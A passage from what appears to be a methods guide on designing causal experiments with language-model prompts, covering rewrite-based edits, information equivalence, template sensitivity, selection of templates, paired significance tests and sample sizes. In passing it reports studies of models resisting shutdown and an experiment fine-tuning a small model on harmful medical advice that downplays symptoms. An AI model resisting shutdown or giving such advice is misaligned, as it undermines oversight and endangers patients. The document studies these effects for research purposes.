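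A rewriter might add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and cut them when asked to shorten one, so the number of facts would change with the length. Rewriting a text and then rewriting it back can also change its original meaning. One of the published samples calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, though the text is labeled as not positive. GPT-4o changed "great" to "wonderful" and then, when rewriting it back, to "disappointing". The three versions scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The double rewrite gives an effect of 0.052, compared with 0.002 for the single rewrite, mostly because it compares praise with complaint instead of comparing two degrees of praise. Someone has to read a sample of the rewrites to notice this.

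In the full vowel experiment, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as Reber and colleagues added errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. When they then measured several leading reward models, simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They concluded that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One model, designed to reduce length bias and other faults, had improved on length less than it first appeared.

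The same subtraction should work for prompts, with the behavior rate r in place of the score R. The assumption about interactions is harder to meet, though, because a rate can't go below 0 or above 1. If correcting a prompt's spelling lowers the rate of a behavior from 60% to 2%, a second edit that would lower it by 30 points on its own can lower it by at most 2 more.

### What a reader fills in

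Rewriting twice doesn't remove the effect of what an edit implies. If "$8" suggests an expensive shop, changing it back to "$5" removes that suggestion along with the higher price, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

Political scientists have faced this problem in surveys of people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country that would soon have a nuclear bomb and asked whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. Researchers use such surveys to learn whether democracy itself makes people less willing to attack. But a reader who learns that a country is a democracy may also picture a rich country in Europe.

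Information equivalence is the requirement that the two versions leave readers with the same beliefs about the background. If Z is the wording and B(Z) is what a given reader believes about the background after reading it, the requirement is

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every reader

Dafoe and colleagues checked for unwanted inferences with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They asked about ten background facts as they stood ten years earlier, including the country's region, religion and trade with the United States. The country's present form of government couldn't have caused these facts. Yet average answers to all ten questions differed between the two versions of the basic story, always in the direction one would expect from real democracies. So an experimenter can often predict the unwanted inferences by asking what usually accompanies the edited feature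 in the real world.

Telling readers that the situation was general and not about a specific country didn't help. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion or region. Dafoe and colleagues had most success with a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president and the democracy survive. Whether the shot kills the president has nothing to do with the country's religion, so readers had little reason to change their beliefs about that religion.

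All three versions of the story led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. An edit that fails a placebo test can still lead to the right conclusion, but the experimenter needs another reason to believe that conclusion.

### When a price changes everything else

Gui and Toubia (2023) found the same problem in language models in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They tested whether a model playing a customer would respond to prices as people do. They set 11 prices for each of 40 supermarket products, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked GPT-4o mini 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product. They also surveyed about 1,000 people.

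People bought less as prices rose. The model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even without the price of zero, which might have distorted its responses.

Gui and Toubia looked for the reason by having the model fill in blanks, such as what the product had cost last time. When the stated price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. These patterns make sense in a real shop, where expensive milk is often sold beside other expensive milk and very cheap milk may be about to expire.

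Suppose we raise the product's price from $5 to $8 to measure the effect of that change alone. In this made-up example, the higher price cuts purchases by 40 percentage points if the rival product stays at $5. If the model also treats the rival as costing $8, and that increase adds back 30 points, we would see a fall of only 10 points. We might then wrongly report that the product's price has little effect on the model's choices.

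The blanks don't prove that this happened, because the model filled them in and made its purchases in separate conversations, but they do show that the prompt left these things open. In Pearl's notation, Gui and Toubia wanted P(purchase | do(price = $8)), but the prompt could equally be read as a request for P(purchase | price = $8), the chance that a customer buys when the price *happens* to be $8. The two probabilities differ, and a model's answer to a given prompt can be right for only one of them, so a more capable model doesn't remove the ambiguity.

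### Stating the background, and what it costs

Adding a missing detail to a prompt to hold it fixed can make the model give that detail too much weight. When Gui and Toubia set the price of Coca-Cola's rival at Coca-Cola's own usual price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt led the simulated customers to base their decisions on it.

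Adding facts about the customer had a similar drawback. Gui and Toubia started with 14 demographic details and added psychological measures in stages, up to 30 details in all. The model's predictions of real people's choices got better at first and then worse. They suggest that each extra fact drew attention to something people would normally ignore, though the errors alone aren't enough to confirm this.

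Some details also can't be stated without making the scene strange. Dafoe and colleagues point out that no Western European democracy uses Sharia law in criminal trials, so a story that specifies both doesn't match any real country. Stating one fact can even strengthen an inference about another. If a story is set in the Middle East, the word "democracy" is stronger evidence about the country's likely religion than it would be elsewhere.

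Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised instructions, they tell it that the price is random and give the range. Predictions improved for every model they tried, up to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. But the comparison is itself fat-handed, because the revised instructions also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may have come from the new role.

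Telling the model about the experiment is also a poor remedy when the study is about the model's own behavior, because it may then behave differently. Making chance part of the story avoids this. For example, a prompt could say that a fault in the shop's computer had given this one product a random price. The details need care, though. Dafoe and colleagues used a story about a firm that awarded childcare places by lottery, and people who read that they had won still pictured the firm differently from those who read that they had lost. The story didn't give the odds, so losing may have suggested that the firm offered very few places.

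### Copying the words of a cause

An edit can avoid all these problems and still fail to produce the intended cause. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a prompt meant to apply social pressure: "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" People conform partly because they want to belong or fear losing status. If this prompt makes the model agree more often, the model may only be continuing the text the way such text usually continues. Lin calls this a manipulation-validity failure.

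It is one entry in a longer list of threats to experiments on language models. Lin draws on two traditions in psychology. Psychometrics asks what a score means, so a researcher who gives a model an anxiety questionnaire has to show that the answers measure something like anxiety. The causal tradition asks four things about an experiment:

- whether the manipulation caused the change, or something that came with it did (Lin puts the price problem here)
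- whether the result holds for other prompts, models and populations
- whether the manipulation and the measured outcome stand for what the researcher says they do, which is where the social-pressure prompt goes wrong
- whether the statistics are sound, for example whether someone has treated 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants

The evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately and consistently, but one who claims that a model conforms to social pressure needs much more evidence. A companion guide, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), recommends naming a measurement after the behavior it records unless there is evidence for the psychological term. The result above would then be described as "agrees more often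 after a statement of consensus".

That plainer result is still useful to anyone who deploys the model. Lin objects to inferring conformity from it, and further prompts can partly test that inference. The model might be treating the consensus as evidence that X is true, which is often reasonable. If so, it should agree less when the prompt adds that nobody in the group has looked into the matter. An experimenter can run that test without settling whether a model could ever want to belong.

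### A short procedure

Suppose a model reviews a budget that contains an arithmetic error, and we suspect that it approves the budget more often when colleagues support it. The edit adds the sentence "Everyone on the team agrees that the budget is right." Before concluding that the colleagues' support had any effect, we can run four checks.

1. **Manipulation check.** In a separate conversation, show the model each version and ask how many of the team support the budget. If the answers don't differ, the edit hasn't conveyed the feature, and finding no effect would mean little. Then ask about things that should be the same in both versions, such as how experienced the team is and whether anyone has checked the sums. Any answer that moves points to a rival explanation. These answers show how the model describes the scene when asked, which may not be what guides its review.

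2. **Placebo edit.** Add a sentence of similar length in the same place but without the feature, such as "Everyone on the team received the budget on Monday morning." This should do almost nothing. If approval rises from 20% to 50% with the real edit and to 35% with the placebo, about half of the apparent effect may come from mentioning the team at all.

3. **Reversed edit.** Write "Nobody on the team agrees that the budget is right" and see whether approval falls. It's also worth reversing whatever comes along with the feature. Dafoe and colleagues worried that readers might simply feel sympathy for a president who survives a shooting. So they wrote another story in which the target was a dictator, whose death brought democracy. The effect of the killing switched direction, as it should if readers were responding to democracy.

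4. **Several edits with the same feature.** Convey the support through a vote count, a page of signatures, or a string of short replies from colleagues. Each has side effects of its own, in length or tone or formality, but they are different side effects. If approval rises by a similar amount every time, the colleagues' support is the likeliest cause.

The last check can't rule out inferences that a model draws from the feature however it is worded. If the whole team supports a budget, a model may infer that somebody has added it up, whether the team signed it or voted for it. To separate the support from that inference, every version of the scenario has to state that nobody on the team has checked the sums. That sentence needs a placebo edit too, since it might be enough to make the model check them itself.

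## Separating the effect of content from the effect of wording and format

An experimenter could present the budget with the request "Review this budget and say whether you approve it," or write "Please go through the figures below and give your decision" and lay the figures out as a table. A template is the wording and layout used to present the same content. The colleagues' support might raise approval under one template and have no effect under another, and an experiment that uses only one template can't detect that difference.

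Since 2023, many studies have measured how prompt templates change models' scores, and researchers have argued about how much of the change is real. Most of these studies measure something slightly different from what a causal experiment measures.

### Two colons and a synonym

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. In one task, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had to classify the stereotype in a short passage. It was right 4.3% of the time with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% of the time without the colons.

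Their procedure, FormatSpread, searches for the best and worst layouts of a prompt:

1. Split the layout into parts, such as the separators after labels, the spacing, the use of capitals and the numbering of options. For each part, list alternatives that leave the meaning alone.
2. Draw a random sample of complete layouts from these alternatives, for example 320 of them.
3. Test the layouts on small batches of questions and keep a tally of right and wrong answers for each. Before every batch, draw a plausible accuracy for each layout based on its tally, then test the layout with the highest draw. Promising layouts get more questions this way.
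4. Spend half the budget looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

With only ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest reported spread was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B on one task. In a search of 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least two points under one layout, another layout reversed their order by at least two points about 14% of the time.

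The spread is the gap between the best and worst results, so testing more layouts can't shrink it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies that tried different numbers of layouts therefore aren't directly comparable, though standard deviations could be compared.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of instructions. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrases per task, discarded the bad ones, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks in all. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, the models ranked in mostly opposite orders under two of the paraphrases. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average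 and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

These results changed how people thought about benchmarks, but they are now of historical interest because the models are obsolete and both teams scored answers by fixed rules. Mizrahi and colleagues used evaluation scripts and exact text matching. Sclar and colleagues checked whether the reply began with the expected answer, or whether the model gave that answer the highest probability among the valid options.

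### How much of it was the scoring

Rules like these can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explained much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and scored the results in two ways.

The first way was the usual one for multiple-choice questions, in which a program compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options and counted the most likely as its answer. But one of the templates asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", and others number the options instead of lettering them. A model that is about to write "I have chosen" may give hardly any probability to a bare "B", so the comparison may poorly predict the answer it would go on to write. The second way was to let the model reply freely. Another model, Gemini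 2.0 Flash, then received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the answers matched.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the model judge. Hua and colleagues also measured how well each pair of templates agreed on the ranking of the four open models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average rose from about 0.30 under the usual scoring to 0.92 under the model judge.

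Several checks count against the possibility that the scores were stable only because a lenient judge accepted everything. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognize equivalent expressions, and the resulting rankings were about as stable as the judge's. A different judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Three students also graded 3,600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judge, though less so for questions about stories. The standard deviation also fell for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.14 to 0.02, so the stability was not simply due to the use of newer models.

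Messing (2026) confirms this in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates, and template wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the overall score. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the length limit cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to wording to 70%.

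So Hua and colleagues are right about much of the older evidence, but their own data still contain a good deal of disagreement. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the students gave Gemma-2 the same grade under all 12 templates for only 52% of the 50 questions they checked. If the model had guessed at random each time among four options, the figure would have been about 3%. The corresponding figure for ARC-Challenge was 86%. Rankings of the four open models on GPQA also remained unstable when based on the judge's grades, with an average correlation of 0.50.

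Changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured sensitivity question by question, as the share of template pairs in which one template gave a correct answer and the other didn't. With 12 templates there are 66 pairs, so a question that a model gets right under six templates scores 36/66, or 0.55, even if the model's overall accuracy is the same under every template. Models were less sensitive where they were more confident, which fits the difference between GPQA and the easier ARC-Challenge. Because changes can cancel out across prompts, an experiment on a single prompt depends more on its template than an average over hundreds of prompts does.

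Reports of sensitivity to wording have continued in 2026, but some are weak. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that rewording a medical question can change a model's advice. The main results come from 100 questions per condition and old models such as GPT-3.5. That model's rate of valid answers fell from 99% to 94% when the sentence structure changed. Two of the four measures score a reply by its similarity to a reference text, so a correct answer in different words can score poorly. The paper also wrongly lists "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds).

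A more serious worry is that the wording of the model judge's own prompt can affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges compare pairs of responses to ten questions under two equivalent instructions, with 20 trials each. Switching instructions reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a key, which is what Hua's judge did. The judge in an experiment on behavior therefore needs a question with a definite answer, and it's worth rewording that question to see whether the measured effect changes.

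### When the template changes the effect

Suppose the model reviews the budget under a plain template and a formal one. The invented numbers below illustrate two possible results for the formal template.

| Template | Approval without the support | Approval with the support | Effect of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Formal, if it only shifts approval | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
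| Formal, if it changes the effect | 40% | 42% | +2 points |

In the middle row, the formal template raises approval by 20 points whether or not the prompt mentions the colleagues' support. This is a main effect of the template. It cancels out when we subtract the approval rate without the support from the rate with it, so our conclusion about the support still holds. In the bottom row, mentioning the support affects approval under the plain template but hardly at all under the formal one. This is an interaction between the template and the edit, and it undermines any general claim that the colleagues' support makes the model approve budgets.

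Write r(x, A) for the behavior rate when the experimenter puts input x in template A, and x′ for the edited input. The interaction between templates A and B is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = [r(x′, B) − r(x, B)] − [r(x′, A) − r(x, A)]

This is 30 − 30 = 0 in the first case and 2 − 30 = −28 points in the second.

A sensitivity test that used only the budget without the support would show approval going from 20% to 40% in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them. Most sensitivity studies have this limitation because they vary the template but keep one set of questions. For example, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, for models that answer questions about images, capital letters as option labels raised accuracy by 6 points and double brackets lowered it by 6. That helps people who build benchmarks, but it doesn't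 show whether an edit would have the same effect with different labels. A template can even reverse an edit's effect without changing average approval. If approval went from 50% to 20% under the formal template, the average over the two versions would be 35%, the same as under the plain one.

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, varied the content and the template together. They wrote 50 fictional patient profiles and asked four models to score each patient's risk of hospitalization. Then they added irrelevant facts, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time up to 50, and recorded how far the score moved from its starting point. They did this under four templates, including a neutral one and a "logical" one that asked for explicit causal reasoning.

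Under the neutral template, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores moved further as irrelevant facts accumulated, but there was no sign of this trend under the logical template. A researcher who tested only one template would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the logical template changed the size of the movement from the start. The paper calls this a main effect of the prompt, but the movement was itself the effect of adding facts, so the template changed that effect here too.

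Two features of the study make the result harder to interpret. Panda and colleagues measured movement in either direction, and random variation between replies produces some movement even if the added facts do nothing. If one template makes replies more variable, it will seem to make the model more sensitive to irrelevant facts. The logical template also required the contributions of all the facts to add up exactly to the score, which changed the task as much as the wording. The same difficulty arises whenever instructions differ in substance. For instance, two research teams that worded their instructions differently got different results on whether models resist being shut down.

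Faulty scoring can make an interaction appear where none exists. Suppose the formal template produces approval rates of 40% and 70%, but the scoring program counts only half of the approvals because the model phrases them more elaborately. The measured rates will be 20% and 35%, and the effect will seem to have halved from 30 points to 15. The ceiling on a rate can also produce an interaction, since approval that starts at 90% can rise by only 10 points. Neither problem can turn a positive effect into a negative one, so a reversal is much better evidence of a real interaction than a smaller effect is.

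### Treating templates as a sample

Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. Suppose a psychologist times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster. If the statistical test allows for differences between people but not between words, a significant result applies only to those 40 words, and a few unusually easy nouns could have produced it. In 1973, Herbert H. Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A factor is fixed when the researcher cares only about the values tested, and random when those values are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to describe.

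In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore one source of variation give false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test meant to give them 5% of the time would do so at least half the time. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists still routinely treat people as a sample but not the stimuli, tasks or research sites they also hope to generalize across.

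Experimenters with prompts have one advantage over Clark's colleagues. A word in the reading study usually belongs to only one group, whereas a template can carry both the original content and the edited content. Schuurman (2011), summarizing a reply to Clark's advice, notes that careful matching of items across conditions greatly reduces the bias. Using every template for both versions is the closest match possible, and it removes the template's main effect completely. It does nothing about the interaction, which the experimenter has to measure. A suitable design has four steps:

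1. **Decide what every template must share.** Messing requires the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. A template that asks for an immediate yes or no and one that asks for a written analysis set different tasks, so that difference deserves its own experiment.
2. **Draw the templates from a large pool.** A language model can write the pool. Mizrahi and colleagues judged 84% to 90% of their machine-written paraphrases correct, and removing the bad ones barely changed the rankings of models. For an experiment on edits it's still worth reading those drawn, since a paraphrase that hints at the right decision could change the effect.
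3. **Cross the templates with the edit.** Send the original and the edited content in every template, with the same number of replies for each. Using one template for the original and another for the edit would mix the two effects beyond repair.
4. **Compute the effect separately for each template.** Then report the average, how widely the effects vary, and the templates themselves.

Suppose we do this with five templates and collect 100 replies to each version under each template, giving 500 replies to the original and 500 to the edit. We might get the following results, which are again invented.

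| Template | Without the support | With the support | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| 2 | 35% | 80% | +45 |
| 3 | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | +50 |
| 5 | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| Average | 24% | 51% | +27 |

If we pool the replies and forget the templates, we are comparing 24% of 500 with 51% of 500. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 500 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 500) ≈ 0.029

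which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 33 points. That looks like a precise result.

If we want to know about templates in general, though, we have a sample of only five effects. Their standard deviation is 21.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 21.5 / √5 ≈ 9.6 points. With five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from just above 0 to about 54 points. The average is still 27 points, but the interval is more than four times as wide, and the true average effect could be close to zero.

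Collecting more replies would hardly help. For k templates with n replies to each version under each template, the variance of the average effect is

σ² / k + s² / (kn)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effect across templates, and s² is the random variation between replies, which for rates is r(1 − r) + r′(1 − r′), averaged over the templates. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In this example, σ is about 21 points after we subtract the variation between replies. Collecting ten times as many replies with the same five templates would narrow the interval only from ±27 points to about ±26. Spreading the original 500 replies per version over 20 templates, 25 each, would narrow it to about ±11, assuming that the effect varies as much across the new templates as across the old ones.

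Messing found the same pattern in real data, using models to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. An interval calculated from a single judge and template should have contained the average over all the study's judges and templates 95% of the time. It did so reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons had narrowed the interval around the result for one setup, which differed slightly from the overall average.

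Collecting only one reply per prompt causes the opposite error, because researchers can mistake chance differences between replies for effects of the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes this as another version of Clark's fallacy and recommends collecting several replies to each prompt so that a statistical model can separate chance variation from the effects of wording.

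The pooled interval is sometimes appropriate. A company that reviews every budget with one fixed template needs to know the effect under that template, so it should collect more replies. Claims about the model need the wider interval. Even that interval covers only templates like those in the pool, and 20 paraphrases by one language model may resemble each other more than 20 requests by different people would.

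When the effects vary as much as they do in the table, the next step is to look for a reason. Perhaps templates 3 and 5 both ask the model to check the budget line by line, and a model that checks the sums relies less on its colleagues' opinion. Adding that request to the other three templates would test the idea. Some researchers regard such sensitivity to the template as informative about the model, and here it would suggest a more specific and useful claim than the average does.

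### Reporting only the template that worked

Most people adjust a scenario's wording until the model understands the task and the behavior appears, and then collect data with the final version. By then they have tried several templates and kept the one with the largest effect, often without thinking of it as a choice.

The resulting bias is easy to estimate. If the measured effects under K templates vary around their average with standard deviation σ, in a roughly normal distribution, the largest will exceed the average by about

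E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten templates the first factor is about 1.5. So if an edit has no effect on average and σ is 10 points, the best of ten templates will show an effect of about 15 points. Messing uses this formula to study benchmark scores, citing a report that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard before launch and that only the top score was published. Messing also cites a re-analysis of studies that use language models to label text, in which a deliberate choice of model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

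Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers who pick the best template to check it on new examples. This catches a template that scored best by luck, because its advantage will disappear. But if the edit really has a large effect under that template and little under the others, the effect will reappear on the new examples, and the experimenter may feel reassured about a claim that is still too broad. Testing the claim requires new templates as well as new examples.

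A practical rule is to get the scenario working with one set of templates and measure the effect with a second set, which the experimenter writes or samples before seeing any results. The experimenter should also report how many templates they tried. Searching for a template that produces an extreme result is still reasonable when the claim is only that a model *can* behave in some way, because one template is enough to establish that.

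## Measuring an effect and testing factors in combination

After checking the edit and choosing the templates, an experimenter still has to decide whether the behavior rate changed by more than chance would produce. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, meaning they trained the finished model further on new examples. They trained one copy on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms. They trained the other on correct advice as a placebo, because a change that appeared in both copies could come from extra training of any kind.

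A program measured how often each version of the model recommended urgent care by searching its responses to 93 descriptions of medical emergencies for urgent phrases, allowing for negations. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of the scenarios, the harmful version in 10.8% and the placebo version in 36.6%.

The researchers then treated the three versions as black boxes and tested each scenario with and without the clause "but it's probably something serious". If the harmful training had made the model less sensitive to signs of danger, the clause should affect that version less than the other two.

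### Counting the scenarios that switch

Each scenario produces a pair of answers, one with the clause and one without. In most pairs the model recommends urgent care both times or neither time, and those pairs don't show which way the clause pushes. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that switch. Let b be the number of scenarios that switch to urgent care when the clause is added, and c the number that switch away from it. If the clause has no effect on average, a scenario that switches is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n = b + c switches, the chance of seeing c or fewer in the unexpected direction is

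p = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

The published figures for the original model are consistent with 11 scenarios switching to urgent care and two switching away, a rise of 9.7 percentage points. That gives p = (1 + 13 + 78) / 8,192 ≈ 0.011. This one-sided test can detect only whether the clause raises the rate, so the researcher should choose the direction before seeing the data. A two-sided test would double the p-value.

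This exact version of the test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 situations with no real effect. The rate averaged 2.0%, although the test allows 5%. They recommend subtracting half the probability of the observed split, which here lowers p to about 0.006. With that change, the false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

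Testing three versions of the model makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and the clause did nothing, at least one would reach the 5% threshold about 14% of the time. Holm's correction sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and raises any corrected value that would fall below the one before it to match. For the original model, this gives 0.0112 × 3 ≈ 0.034, as Ciaperoni and colleagues report. The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, so *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies it to all of them, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

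The researchers used a paired bootstrap to show how large the effect might be. They drew 93 scenarios at random from the original 93, allowing repeats and keeping each scenario's two answers together, and calculated the effect. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 11 switches one way and two the other, the interval is about 2 to 17 points.

The interval would be much wider without the pairing. With 93 scenarios for one version of the prompt and a different 93 for the other, rates of 29% and 39% would give an interval from about −4 to 23 points. Pairing helps because a description that sounds alarming tends to get the same recommendation with or without the clause, and subtracting one answer from the other removes the effect the description has on both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision.

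Based on these figures, the clause raised the rate by about 4 points in the placebo version and about 1 point in the harmful version. Neither increase is statistically significant. Testing whether the harmful training made the model ignore the warning requires comparing these two effects. The effect was 3.2 points smaller in the harmful version, a difference of three scenarios out of 93 that could easily be chance. Finding a significant effect before the training and no significant effect after it is therefore not enough to show that the harmful training made the model ignore the warning.

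There is fair evidence that the clause affected the original model, but not that bad advice in particular changed the response to the clause. The clause also gives the writer's opinion and no new symptom, so the original model may have been agreeing with the writer. Adding an alarming symptom in neutral words would help show whether the model responds to the symptoms or to the writer's opinion.

### How many responses are enough

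Suppose we expect a behavior rate of 20% for the original prompt and 10% for the edited one. The number of responses needed in each arm (each version of the prompt) depends on two thresholds. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called the power of the experiment. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two separate groups:

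n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two thresholds. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.10, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 197 responses per arm. A slightly different version of the formula gives 199, so 200 is a good figure to remember.

Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of responses needed to detect it. Distinguishing 20% from 15% takes about 900 responses per arm. Thirty per arm were plenty for the huge effect of the parameter names in Gemma's script, but they would detect a fall from 20% to 10% only about one time in five. The measured difference would have to be at least about 18 points to be significant, so any significant result would greatly exaggerate the true 10-point effect. Naqvi and colleagues warn that published effects from small studies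 tend to be too large for this reason, and that a new study planned around them will also be too small.

### More responses or more scenarios

We could get 200 responses per arm by sending one scenario 200 times or 200 scenarios once each. Repeating one scenario is enough to investigate why a model gave dangerous advice in a particular conversation. Estimating the average effect across scenarios requires many of them, but a single response per arm reveals little about the effect in any one scenario.

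Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. As with templates, collecting more responses reduces only the first. Miller gives a sample-size formula that includes both. It was written for comparing two models, but it works equally well for two versions of a prompt:

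number of scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest average effect we want to detect, and K is the number of responses to each version of each scenario. The σ² terms measure how much the responses to one prompt vary, and ω² measures how much the true effect varies between scenarios.

Miller's example has 198 questions, with ω² equal to 1/9 and each σ² equal to 1/6. Collecting ten responses per version of each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Collecting the same total number of responses from 1,980 questions, with one response per version of each, would lower it to about 4.2 points. With only 198 questions, it would stay above 6.6 points even with unlimited responses.

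That favors adding scenarios over collecting more responses to each one, but good scenarios take work to write, and repeating them is often worthwhile too. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging several answers per problem lowered it further to between 2 and 4.

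Setting the temperature to zero does not replace running each scenario repeatedly, because it rounds each scenario's behavior rate to 0 or 1. Miller calculates that this triples the variance between scenarios if the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Ten responses to each of 20 scenarios also don't count as 200 independent observations. Naqvi and colleagues correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations in each group and ICC is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. If a third of the variation lies between scenarios, the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 200 responses estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 50 independent ones would. Paraphrases of one scenario also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it calculates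 uncertainty. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the grouping.

### Removing one cue at a time

The medical experiment changed one thing in the prompt, but most scenarios contain several factors that might matter. A one-at-a-time design, which changes each factor separately from a fixed starting point, can give badly wrong answers.

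In the earlier example, a model reviews a budget with an arithmetic error. Suppose its prompt contains two cues that might lead it to approve: a statement that colleagues support the budget and a deadline of today. Here are the approval rates for two invented models.

| Model | Neither cue | Support only | Deadline only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-cue model | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
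| Both-cues model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

We start with the full prompt and delete one cue at a time. The either-cue model still approves every time, so neither cue seems to matter, although deleting both would stop the behavior completely. The both-cues model stops approving whichever cue we delete, so each cue seems to explain everything. Its two effects add up to 200 points, twice the behavior we set out to explain. If we start with neither cue and add each one alone, the errors reverse, and each cue seems to explain everything in the either-cue model and nothing in the both-cues model.

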